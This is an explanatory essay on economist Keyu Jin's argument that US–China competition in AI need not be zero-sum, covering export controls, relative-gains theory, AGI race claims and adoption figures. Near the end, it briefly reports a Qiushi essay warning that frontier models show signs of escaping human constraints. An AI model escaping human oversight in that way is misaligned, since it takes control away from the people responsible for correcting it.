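# Keyu Jin on the US–China AI race and whether technological competition must be zero-sum

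## Who Keyu Jin is and what the AI race argument is about

Keyu Jin is a Chinese economist who studies international macroeconomics and China's economy. In a book, op-eds and interviews, Jin argues that the United States and China can both gain from competing in technology, that American restrictions on Chinese firms have tended to spur those firms on, and that asking which country will win belongs to an "old playbook". Much of American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) is based on the opposite premise, that the two countries are in a race only one of them can win.

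Jin comes from Beijing, holds three Harvard degrees including a doctorate, and spent fifteen years as a tenured professor at the London School of Economics (LSE), according to the World Economic Forum's *Jin Keyu*. Jin then probably moved to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The World Economic Forum and the World Bank both introduced Jin as a professor there in June and July 2025, and in October 2025 the university's own magazine, HKUST Business Review, listed Jin as chair of HKUST's Center for Geoeconomics and a visiting lecturer at Harvard and the LSE. However, the host in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Keyu Jin*, from August 2025, still places Jin at the LSE, and so does Project Syndicate's undated author page, *Keyu Jin*.

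Some of Jin's academic papers are about why Chinese households save so much. One reason, Jin told Fridman, is the one-child policy. Chinese parents spend a lot on each child's tutoring, schooling and eventually a flat, so a family with one child spends less and saves more than a family with several. More recently, Jin and co-authors have studied how city governments promote electric vehicles.

*The New China Playbook: Beyond Socialism and Capitalism*, which Viking published in 2023, brought this material to general readers. Its best-known idea is what Jin calls the mayor economy. Leaders in Beijing set the direction and decide which local officials are promoted, demoted or jailed. The officials work out how to deliver, and they compete for promotion. For a long time they were judged on GDP growth, so the mayor of Nanjing would try to beat the next city's figure. More recently innovation and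 billion-dollar startups have counted too. Jin credits this system with China's strength in solar panels and electric cars, but also blames it for waste (some 80 cities making electric vehicles) and for weak household consumption, since raising consumption did little for a mayor's career.

In July 2025, Indermit Gill questioned Jin's reliability as a guide to China while chairing the World Bank's *A Book Talk with Keyu Jin* (2025). He found the book very positive, called Jin "a super elite" and asked how someone with her background could know what ordinary Chinese people live through. Jin pointed to the time she had spent with local governments and entrepreneurs. Gill then disputed the book's claim that supply and demand govern capital and labour in China, citing state-directed credit and official limits on where people may move. Jin conceded that the state still had a heavy hand. It is fair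 to read Jin as a well-informed and sympathetic interpreter of the Chinese system who is open about its faults but whose broad claims sometimes need qualifying.

### "If we don't build it, China will"

Jin is answering a claim that is closer to a slogan than to any one author's thesis: "If we don't build it, China will." The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Is China Winning the Technological Arms Race?* (2026), the page for a podcast episode with Jin, opens with this line. The host calls it the rallying cry of the companies and governments now building AI as fast as they can, and doubts that it holds up. The reasoning behind it is that whoever first reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, will become the next superpower.

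The argument is that AGI is near, that it will arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it will gain a lead nobody else can close. Since China is trying to build AGI, the argument goes, any American delay, whether from regulation or caution, would give China that lead.

That would make the contest zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains the other loses. Chess is zero-sum, and so is market share, because the shares must add up to 100%. Sales are not, since two firms in a growing market can both sell more while one of them loses share. The race argument is zero-sum only because of the claim that the lead would be permanent. Without that claim, it describes competition between two large industries, which may both do well or both do badly.

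American worry about an AI race with China dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes what followed. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI pressed American intelligence officials for billions in public money, saying that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Defence contractors made a similar case for military AI, and the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

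The AGI version of the race argument took hold in Washington under President Biden, particularly after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Two widely read essays brought it to a larger audience in 2024. In one, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed that allied democracies scale up AI quickly while keeping key chips from their rivals. In the other, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake.

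Under President Trump, the word "race" stayed in use, but its meaning shifted. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close. David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Keeping American chips out of China makes sense if the prize is AGI, but if the prize is market share, selling chips there can look like winning, as the chipmaker Nvidia has more or less argued.

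Transformer's article is a polemic against the race framing, and its author has co-written a forthcoming paper on the same theme. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, has funded two of the think tanks it describes as being behind the Biden strategy, so it is partly criticizing its funder's own side. Its history is useful but cannot settle whether the race is real, because a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

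US officials still describe AI as a race with China. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast episode from June, plays a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In another clip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts the US first and China second, "trailing substantially". Many people reject the idea of a race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* opens with a speaker calling the claim that China will not slow down if America does "complete BS". The economist Jason Furman takes a milder view in *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), saying that being first will probably matter only in some areas.

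As of December 2026, the strongest frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The disputed step in the argument is whether the first country to reach AGI could lock in its lead. If it could, a gap of months would be decisive, but the gap would be fairly minor if AI spreads as most technologies have.

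### Export controls and the CHIPS Act

Two American policies of 2022 come up constantly in this debate, and people often confuse them.

Export controls forbid or require a licence for the supply of certain goods abroad, in this case advanced chips and the tools for making them. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced controls that *A Seismic Shift*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes as the most expansive such action in decades. The rules restrict China's ability to obtain high-end chips with potential military uses, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains that they stopped the American designers Nvidia and AMD from selling China their high-end AI chips. Transformer also lists the parameters of AI models among the restricted items, but CSIS's summary does not include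 them.

The CHIPS Act, which Congress passed a few months earlier, subsidises chip production in the United States.

In the podcast interview, Fridman mentions the CHIPS Act and then immediately asks whether "the export controls" had the reverse of their intended effect. Jin replies that the measures sped up the development of China's domestic capacity, and cites the sanctions on the telecoms company Huawei. She is criticizing the attempt to cut China off, not American subsidies. When Fridman later asks how the US could build up its own chipmaking without tariffs, she recommends strengthening domestic competitiveness with subsidies for innovation and research and support for universities, which is much closer to the CHIPS Act than to the export controls.

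Jin was already criticising American technology restrictions in February 2022, eight months before the October rules on AI chips. She was objecting to measures against particular companies, mainly Huawei and ZTE, and to the Entity List, a US government register of foreign firms that American suppliers need a licence to sell to. Her view at the time that American policy had backfired was therefore not a judgement on the AI chip controls.

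### What Jin has said, and when

Jin's main statements on technological rivalry run as follows.

- 24 February 2022: Jin, in *America Is Fueling Chinese Techno-Nationalism*, a column for Project Syndicate, argued that the American campaign against Chinese technology firms had pushed China towards self-reliance.
- 27 October 2022: Jin, in *How China Is Fighting the Chip War With America*, a New York Times op-ed, wrote that the new controls had renewed China's determination to catch up, but that in some advanced chips it might be ten years or more behind.
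- 16 May 2023: Jin (2023), in *The U.S. Tech Industry Needs China*, an adaptation from the book for TIME, held that Chinese competition could spur American industry as Japanese competition did in the 1980s.
- June 2025: at "Summer Davos" in Tianjin, according to the World Economic Forum's *Day 3 at ‘Summer Davos’ 2025* (2025), Jin called the decoupling of the two economies an "absolute illusion" and expected much more technological competition.
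- 23 July 2025: at the World Bank, Jin described China's role in spreading and adopting technology as complementary to that of the US.
- August 2025: Jin told Fridman that "the winning idea is part of the old playbook", because many countries hold chokepoints over one another (products that one country controls and others cannot quickly replace).
- 27 January 2026: Jin was the guest on the podcast *Machines Like Us*, in the episode that opens with the slogan about China.
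- 10 April 2026: Jin, in *Commentaries by Keyu Jin*, observed that China was producing breakthroughs in AI and electric vehicles at an accelerating pace while its economic growth continued to slow.

The Fridman interview and the World Bank talk have full published transcripts, which makes them the best evidence of what Jin thinks. The World Economic Forum's live blog from Tianjin quotes only a few sentences from her. The phrase "zero-sum game" in that blog comes from another speaker, the Cornell economist Eswar Prasad.

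One idea in Jin's statements has hardly changed over time, while another appeared late. The older idea is that outside pressure does China good, and it predates the dispute over chips. *Opinion pieces*, a list of Jin's published columns, includes a Financial Times article from May 2018 on how a trade war could hasten Chinese reforms and another from January 2019 in which Jin called the trade war "a strategic gift". Jin therefore did not invent the thesis to explain the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled American observers in January 2025. But Jin also held it before there was much evidence about AI chips to base it on.

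Jin's refusal to ask who wins came late. In October 2022 she was still describing "a race for technological supremacy" and "the ultimate competition between two radically different systems". Her Project Syndicate column, which a New Zealand site reprinted as *Keyu Jin thinks the US should be careful what it wishes for*, ends with China aiming at "global primacy". Even in the TIME article, which is about mutual benefit, she closes by urging readers to "innovate to win".

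In these pieces, AI is usually one industry among several, alongside solar panels, batteries, electric cars and chips. When Fridman asked whether China could outrun the United States in the AI race, Jin talked about the cost of DeepSeek's approach, the effect of export controls and how leverage weakens with use. She did not mention AGI in her reply, although it is the main worry of the people who most want America to win the race.

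## Whether both countries can gain from competing in AI

Jin draws on the economics of trade to argue that both countries can gain, and her reasoning applies to solar panels and electric cars as much as to AI.

### Jin's case

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Jin describes a division of labour between the two countries. She expects the US to lead for some time in zero-to-one innovation, meaning the invention of something new. Chinese companies, in her view, are better at the later stages of cutting costs, producing in bulk and getting the product into use. On this account, the US earns the most per invention, China earns from volume, and poorer countries get technology they can afford. Jin calls the two approaches "quite compatible" and says she doesn't know what all the fuss is about.

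Competition can benefit both countries only if inventors get paid. In the same interview, Jin said that Chinese entrepreneurs have "no qualms about copying" and that China protects intellectual property (IP) weakly. If a Chinese competitor copies an American product and sells it cheaply, the American firm has paid for the research but gets little of the income. Weak IP protection is currently a gap in the argument that both countries gain, though Jin expects protection to improve as China gets richer. She says a country that wants to live by innovation must have strict protection.

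The division of labour is also less clear than it was, because American and Chinese AI companies increasingly sell similar products. After the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, The National (2026) wrote that China seemed to have caught up in model performance. That is probably an overstatement, since the best Chinese models are still some months behind. Two countries that make the same thing can still both gain, as Germany and Japan do with cars, but the gain then comes from competition rather than specialisation.

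Jin also argues that a strong rival makes a country improve itself. Her TIME article lists American companies that learned from Chinese ones: Facebook took ideas from the payment function in the Chinese app WeChat, and Amazon's Prime Day resembles China's Singles Day. Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD have pushed each other to make better and cheaper cars. Another of her examples is solar panels, whose cost had fallen by 80% since 2010.

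The solar example complicates Jin's argument. She says Americans pioneered the industry, but China has completely dominated the manufacturing for more than a decade. Panel buyers have gained, but American panel makers mostly have not. The same could happen on a larger scale. In *The China Shock in the AI Era*, Huang (2026) warns that China's dominance in manufacturing and the rise of AI could together create massive new economic imbalances. A country can gain overall while many of its workers, who are also voters, lose.

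Jin also argues that the two economies are still tied together, though less visibly. At Summer Davos in June 2025, she accepted that direct trade and investment were separating, but the World Economic Forum quoted her as saying that the countries were "more embedded with each other indirectly than ever before". She told Fridman that China is one of the largest exporters of intermediate goods, the parts that other countries build into finished products, so American tariffs on Mexico or Canada also raise the cost of Chinese parts. Figures in her 2022 op-ed suggest what a break would cost in chips. She wrote that China imported more than $400 billion worth of them in 2021, and that American semiconductor companies got 30% of their revenue from sales to China.

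Jin concludes that a fragmented world would leave both countries poorer. Both did very well under the American-led order, which kept the peace and protected the sea lanes. She called it an illusion that Americans or Chinese would be better off in a "rule of a jungle kind of world". She also thinks the US would lose influence by cutting economic ties with China, because a country has little leverage over an economy it no longer deals with. This is a good argument against a complete break, but a weaker one against restricting a few products, which is what the chip controls set out to do.

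Jin also wants China to leave room for other countries' industries and rely more on its own consumers. Its companies are very competitive, she told Fridman, but "you just can't dominate everything". This is a significant concession, because it implies that who makes goods matters, not just how cheap they are. Her position seems to be that both sides can gain as long as neither takes too much, which is less striking than her remark about the "old playbook" but easier to defend.

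It also differs greatly from the 2022 op-ed, which described a contest between two systems. The two views are compatible, because countries can race each other and both end up richer, but she did not tell Fridman why her emphasis had changed.

### The comparison with Japan

Jin's main historical evidence is Japan. In the late 1970s, Japanese chipmakers began to pull ahead in an industry that Americans had founded. In TIME, Jin describes how the US responded by changing its own institutions. In 1980 Congress passed the Stevenson-Wydler Act, which helped national laboratories and universities work with industry, and the Bayh-Dole Act, which encouraged universities to license their discoveries. American chipmakers borrowed Japanese manufacturing methods and concentrated on fewer products. By the mid-1990s they had 72% of the market in micro components, the category that includes microprocessors.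 Jin retold the story to Fridman in 2025 to support her advice to build up domestic industry instead of using tariffs.

But the US used both protection and reform. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips below cost and to open more of its market to foreign chipmakers. The following year the Reagan administration decided that Japan was not complying and put 100% tariffs on some Japanese electronics. Jin mentions the tariffs in TIME, along with export limits and patent suits, but thinks the reforms mattered more. She may be right, but the recovery followed both protection and reform, so it does not show that reform alone would have been enough.

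Japanese chipmakers also fared badly, declining for decades after holding about half the world market in the late 1980s. American firms and computer buyers gained, but a Chinese official reading this history might well conclude that China should never sign such an agreement.

Japan was also an ally. It relied on the US for its defence, which gave Washington leverage in the talks, and Americans had little reason to fear that Japanese chips would end up in weapons aimed at them. Neither is true of China. American worries about lost jobs and market share were much the same in the 1980s, but the military worry behind the AI chip controls was mostly absent.

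### How much a rival's gain matters

The issue that separates the two cases is what scholars of international relations call absolute versus relative gains. Absolute gains are what a country gains in itself, and relative gains are what it gains compared with its rival. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and not Jin's.

Suppose that open trade in AI would be worth 6 to the US and 10 to China. Each government then subtracts from its own gain some multiple, k, of the other's gain:

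score = own gain − k × rival's gain

If k is 0, a government does not care what its rival gets. If k is 1, it minds each unit its rival gains as much as it values a unit of its own.

| k | US score | China score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 | −4 | +4 | 0 |

The same trade is good for both countries in the top row and zero-sum in the bottom row. The US would reject it well before the bottom row, because its score turns negative once k passes 0.6. An American official who dislikes Chinese gains fairly strongly and expects China to gain more can therefore oppose the trade without believing that the contest is strictly zero-sum. If the same 16 units were split evenly, both scores would stay positive for any k below 1.

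The political scientist Joseph Grieco used a similar coefficient in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), but applied it to the gap between the two sides' gains rather than to the rival's whole gain. Grieco argued that governments worry about gaps because a trading partner may later become an enemy, and that k is higher between long-term adversaries than between allies. On that view, k is high for the United States when it competes with China but was low when it competed with Japan, an ally.

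In a 1991 reply, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal showed that the worry about relative gains weakens quickly when there are more than two countries. If the US refuses a profitable trade with China and other countries accept it, the US falls behind them. This supports Jin's remark to Fridman that the matter was not "just about the US and China". Robert Powell, in another 1991 reply, *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that relative gains matter when a rival could use them to attack. Where using force would do the attacker more harm than good, states can cooperate even if one gains more.

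Powell's version seems the most useful for AI. A country would struggle to use the profits from cheap solar panels to attack a rival, at least quickly, but it could more easily attack with an AI that finds flaws in the rival's computer networks. Jin in effect assumes a low k for technology in general, while her critics assume a high k for frontier AI.

### The argument that the first to AGI wins

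Most people who see the AI race as zero-sum accept that trade in ordinary goods is not. They think AGI is different because it could do AI research.

A lab with an AI as good as its own researchers could run thousands of copies of it, day and night, to design a better one. The better AI would do research faster, so the next improvement would come sooner. This is usually called recursive self-improvement. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the leading country is six months ahead and AI makes its research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has done five years of work at the old speed. It could then build better weapons, break into its rival's networks and automate its own economy before the rival could respond. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. If it is possible, a short lead at the right moment is worth more than any amount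 of trade, and those who hold this view would much rather a democracy had that lead than the Chinese Communist Party.

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared AI chips to nuclear weapons, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). If the competition is zero-sum, the comparison is fair, because revenue would not justify arming a rival. The head of Google DeepMind said at the same meeting that Chinese technology was just months behind. On the zero-sum view, that makes the question of chip sales more urgent. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025, "Winning the AI Race", also promised the winner overwhelming economic and military advantages, according to QOSHE's *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which calls the premise misleading.

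Jin's case does not address this argument. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, tried to answer it on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast. He said that intelligence is not omniscience, and that real breakthroughs need experiments, which take time and access to the world. This is a serious objection for weapons or medicines, but it is less convincing for AI research, where the experiments run on computers. Graylin also said that most Chinese labs are not trying to build AGI and want AI that is good enough to put into every industry. If he is right, "if we don't build it, China will" is a poor reason to hurry. But it would not follow that AGI is harmless to the country that comes second, whether or not that country was racing.

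Furman, the Harvard economist, accepts part of the argument. He told Sweet that the race has no finish line, and compared frontier models to ever-faster cars, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour matters to a racing driver but 100 is enough for everyone else. He also doubts that AI companies will dominate as Google did in search or Facebook in social networking. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, but they can use ChatGPT even if their friends use Claude, and switching is easy. This supports the claim in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI is a contest in which "multiple winners coexist". Furman made an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work".

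In terms of the example, Furman's k is high for hacking and spying and low for almost everything else. A compromise that allowed free trade in most AI but tightly controlled the dangerous part would be hard to carry out, because a single frontier model can do a company's accounts and also look for security flaws in a power grid's software, and the same chips can train both abilities.

### Dangers that both countries share

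A different objection to the race is that both countries could lose it, because competition may make them careless. People often confuse this with Jin's argument, which is that competition makes both sides richer. Those worried about carelessness would not be reassured that a strong rival makes a country go faster.

Babic and Wong (2026), philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, draw on both arguments in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. They compare AI to a stag hunt, a parable that goes back to Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, or each can catch a rabbit alone. Both outcomes are stable because no hunter does better by changing plans alone, but everyone prefers the stag. For the US and China, the stag represents partly commercial gains and partly avoiding disasters, such as a spiral of escalation in which each side overestimates the threat from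 the other.

The argument that the AI race is a stag hunt relies on AI models not being strictly rivalrous, since one person's use of a downloadable model does not stop anyone else from using it. That is true of models but not of chips, since a chip in a Chinese data centre is not available to an American one. Whether a situation is a stag hunt also depends on the payoffs, not on whether people can share the resource. In a stag hunt, nobody wants to abandon the others, because a rabbit is worth less than a share of the stag. People who believe AI could give one country a decisive advantage think the largest payoff would go to a country that kept racing while the other slowed down. If they are right, the AI race is not a stag hunt, and the two countries would need a way to verify each other's promises to cooperate.

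Shared danger is a stronger reason to cooperate when the danger is concrete. Graylin worries most about terrorists and criminal hackers, who do not fear retaliation as governments do. He proposes several measures that would not require either country to give up its lead. He wants hotlines, so that neither government mistakes a terrorist attack for an attack by the other, and he wants each to tell the other about security flaws it finds in banks and power grids. He also wants the makers of machines that synthesise biological molecules, most of them American or Chinese by his account, to block designs known to be dangerous.

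Fear of losing control of AI has also become more common in both countries. In September 2026, analysts said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the two countries risked driving all of humanity "off a cliff". The same month, Chen (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that Chinese experts thought the shared risks would remain even if one country won. The Global Times has an interest in telling Americans to stop competing, but a November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is harder to dismiss because its readers are largely party members. The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

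Even a government committed to rivalry should care about disasters that hurt both countries. Suppose a disaster lowered each country's payoff by 50. If k were 1, each government would count its rival's loss as a gain of 50, score −50 + 50 = 0, and be indifferent to the disaster. No real government would dismiss a catastrophe because its rival had suffered equally, so no government's k can be 1 for everything.

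*Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) recounts how slowly official efforts have moved, even where there is agreement that a danger exists. The two governments last held formal AI talks in 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks, and American officials hoped for a dedicated round before Xi's visit in September. After many delays, the two sides squeezed AI into a meeting on trade. Altman had said that a deal would be "like a one-page document". An essay on China-US Focus is more realistic, because diplomacy based on trust is out of reach. It proposes limited cooperation on particular risks, arguing that the two sides need a shared understanding of the danger more than they need trust.

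### What Jin proposes

Jin's own proposals are about trade and diplomacy. Discussing Taiwan, she told Fridman that the two governments must keep their channels of communication open, and that it had been very dangerous when these risked closing under Biden. She also wants American negotiators to show more respect. She said that saving face matters a great deal to Chinese leaders, and that a negotiator who understood this could push China to do many things that favour the US.

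She has a modest trade deal in mind. China would buy more American goods, let American banks do more business there and protect American companies' IP better. The US would lower its tariffs, though not to where they were before. Both governments could call it a success. In the example above, the deal would move the split from 6 and 10 towards 8 and 8, which makes sense if the obstacle is American resentment of China's larger share. Better IP protection would also help fix the weak point in her division of labour by making sure American inventors get paid.

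However, Jin also listed matters China will not negotiate over, including Taiwan, Hong Kong, the mix of state and private business, and anything that challenges China's technology or security. Advanced chips and frontier models would presumably fall under the last category, so her deal would leave the most contested part of the rivalry unresolved. She has not suggested hotlines for AI incidents, shared safety tests or limits on dangerous models. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's page for her January 2026 appearance on *Machines Like Us* also attributes no view on AGI to her.

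## Whether spreading AI matters as much as inventing it

Jin expects Americans to keep inventing most new technology and does not think China loses much by this. In her view, an economy grows by using a technology, no matter who invented it. Her argument depends on the claims that diffusion, the spread of a technology through the firms and sectors of an economy, matters as much as invention, and that China is unusually good at diffusion. The evidence that diffusion matters is much stronger than the evidence that China excels at it.

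### How Chinese cities build an industry

In the mayor economy, local officials compete on whatever Beijing measures. Jin gave air pollution as an example on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Beijing first asked for cleaner air, mayors did almost nothing for a couple of years, because strict enforcement would have slowed their cities' growth. Then Beijing began to penalise officials for pollution, and within a few years the capital had blue skies.

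In Project Syndicate's *Keyu Jin Says More…*, an interview from May 2023, Jin described how local governments help new companies. A city that wants a battery maker can put up capital, offer cheap land, recruit skilled staff and bring suppliers to one place. Jin thinks this early push is valuable in a new industry, where the market could take a long time to organise supply chains.

Electric cars are her main example. She doubts that China needed 80 cities making them, but suspects it took that many to get the industry started. After that, she says, the state should step back and let competition reduce the field to perhaps five companies. She also says that the cities that pushed the industry hardest did best in both production and patents. Their efforts may not fully explain those results, though, because cities that already had good engineers and suppliers may also have been the most eager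 to push.

The cars have spread, and electric and plug-in hybrid models had taken more than 60% of the Chinese market for six months running, according to Beijing News' *前三季度GDP同比增长4.6%* (2026), a report on official statistics from October. This expansion wasted a lot of capital. Jin concedes that much of the money went to companies that will fail, and calls the system inefficient, "although maybe it's necessary".

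The weak point is the step from 80 carmakers to five. A mayor whose career benefits from a local carmaker has good reason to keep it alive. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (2026), the economists Di Guo and Chenggang Xu complain of "soft budget constraints", meaning that firms overspend because they expect the state to rescue them. The Economist's *China is innovative. Its economy is a mess. Which will win out?* (June 2026) reported weakening demand for Chinese electric cars, which will make the surplus carmakers harder to support.

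The same method may not work for AI. Cities used to raise much of their money by selling land, and the property crash cut that income sharply. Jin also told Fridman that China's long effort to master the petrol engine failed, and that state support has worked best in new industries with no established leader. Many uses of AI in factories and mines fit that description, but frontier models and advanced chips do not, because American companies and their allies developed them first. On Jin's account, then, the mayor economy should help China more with applying AI than with inventing it.

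### Why China invents less

Jin divides innovation into three stages: invention, production and commercialisation, and diffusion. She told Fridman that China's strength in the last two could be at least as powerful as breakthroughs.

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme for the last stage. Jin described it as pushing AI into every plausible sector with the state's help. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*, a summary of a panel discussion, gives the programme's targets as 70% adoption of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China has set up more than 30 national bases where companies can test AI before buying it, according to *China Focus* (2026), a 1 December report from the state news agency Xinhua.

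Jin gives several reasons why China is weaker in zero-to-one work. Its universities do less good basic research than American ones. Investors follow a motto borrowed from volleyball, "short, flat, fast". They want a quick return for little effort, so they avoid research that may never make money. Entrepreneurs copy whatever succeeds, and Jin said that if one coffee shop does well, everybody opens the same one. She also blames the schools. Her own school ranked its pupils from 1 to 800 and displayed the list. She said Chinese students can solve any problem they are given but cannot write their own question, though she admitted to exaggerating a little.

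The argument about schooling is probably the weakest of these. Guo and Xu point out that Chinese researchers make up a significant share of the leading AI teams in the United States, and many of them presumably went to Chinese schools. They also say that major international AI awards almost never go to work done at Chinese institutions. If people from the same schools make breakthroughs in California, the obstacle is more likely to be money and institutions in China than schooling. Jin also argues this. She told Fridman that radical invention needs risky capital and tolerance of both failure and great private wealth, and that China wants the inventions without these conditions. She expects the short-term attitude to fade as the country gets richer, and thinks the slowdown has already weakened it.

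### What the adoption figures show

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers the best historical support for Jin's view of diffusion, although he doubted that China was good at it. His 2024 essay *China's AI Implementation Gap* treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its full benefits only when its users change how they work. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only once factories had reorganised around it.

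Ding argues that countries rise by spreading such technologies widely. Between 1870 and 1914, the United States outgrew Britain and Germany. He credits the use of machine tools across almost every branch of American industry more than dominance in the new electrical and chemical industries.

But Ding found China well behind on this measure. It ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the US. In 2018, more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than twice the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that less than 10% of China's small and medium-sized companies had begun using data-based prediction to improve their operations. Mobile payments and high-speed rail, the usual examples of Chinese speed, were exceptions.

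Most of these numbers predate ChatGPT, and adoption has grown quickly since. The Chinese figures below come from the planning agency, the statistics bureau (reported in Yicai's *国家统计局*, 2026) and a KPMG survey (reported in another article in Xinhua's *China Focus* series, 2026). The US Census Bureau regularly surveys businesses of all sizes. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the overall result, and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) breaks it down by business size. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI*.

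| Firms covered | What counts as using AI | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, "key industries" | Not defined | Over 80% | Xinhua |
| China, manufacturers above an official size | AI in "key scenarios" | Over a third | Yicai |
| China, firms in KPMG's survey | AI agents in technology or IT departments | 81% (69% worldwide) | Xinhua |
| US, all businesses | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
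| US, 250 or more employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 40.7% | Willison |
| US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |

China's 80% and America's 24.6% don't show which country is ahead, because they come from different surveys. Two of the Western surveys include American firms, and their results differ almost threefold, so the choice of firms and the wording of the question strongly affect the results. The Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a bank as one business each. Only KPMG asked Chinese and foreign firms the same question. Its result favours China, but it covers IT departments and compares China with the world rather than with the US.

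American use is also rising fast. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that the Census figure, which counts only AI used to produce goods or services, rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. Under the broader question in the table, it rose from 17.3% to 24.6% in the eleven months to early October 2026.

Chinese official figures also call for caution because mayors may deliver what Beijing measures, as Jin's story about air pollution suggests. If so, a target for AI adoption will produce companies that have adopted AI, whether or not they get much out of it. In a Xinhua article, the economist Zhu Keli warned against putting concepts ahead of practical results in fields such as education and healthcare. Xinhua also acknowledges in the article that many earlier applications never got past the sample-project stage.

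The gap Ding described has therefore probably narrowed, at least among larger firms, but nobody has shown that it has closed. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, Yao Shunyu of the Chinese technology company Tencent still treated it as an open question whether China could develop a mature market for selling AI to businesses.

### Chinese models in American companies

Chinese AI has also spread through the American economy. In November 2026, after a seven-month investigation, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies of all sizes were adopting Chinese open-weight models because these were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best.

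IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, running on servers in the US. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash had used 25 families of Chinese models, and estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

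This is good evidence for Jin's view that a cheap model slightly behind the frontier can be worth more to a business than the best one. But it does not show that China benefits. Airbnb and DoorDash, both American companies, paid the Chinese developers nothing and kept the productivity gains. An open-weight model will spread fastest where firms are most ready to use it, which may well be in the rival country.

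The two chairmen, who want tougher policy towards China, expect it to demand something in return later. They compare the models to the Huawei network equipment that small American carriers bought because it was cheap, and that Congress then set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Some new Chinese model licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The comparison is imperfect because a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded, but it is stronger for companies that will need the next version.

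The chairmen also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American frontier models and copy their abilities. To the extent this is true, part of China's success in the later stages depends on Americans continuing to invent and on Chinese developers using the results without paying for them.

### Whether China has the demand

Guo and Xu mainly object that diffusion needs customers. High wages give American firms a strong reason to automate. China, they argue, has weak demand, too much industrial capacity, high unemployment and persistent deflation, none of which more automation will fix. They trace the problem to the Communist Party's control of resources, which holds down household income and steers capital into state projects.

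They go too far in claiming that no industrial revolution has emerged outside "advanced democratic capitalism". Britain in 1800 was not a democracy by any modern standard, and neither was the German Empire when it led the world in chemicals. Ageing, as well as wages, can lead countries to automate. Jin told Fridman that ageing countries have tended to get richer since 1990 because they adopted automation faster, and China is ageing quickly. Its output of industrial robots rose 29.1% in the first nine months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026).

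The claim about deflation also needs updating. In October 2026, consumer prices were 0.7% higher than a year earlier and factory prices 5.7% higher, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). However, expensive energy caused much of the increase, so it is weak evidence about whether Chinese households want to buy more. Retail sales of goods grew by only 1.1% in the first nine months, while high-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3%. Even the deputy head of the statistics bureau listed strong supply and weak demand among the economy's difficulties, Beijing News reported.

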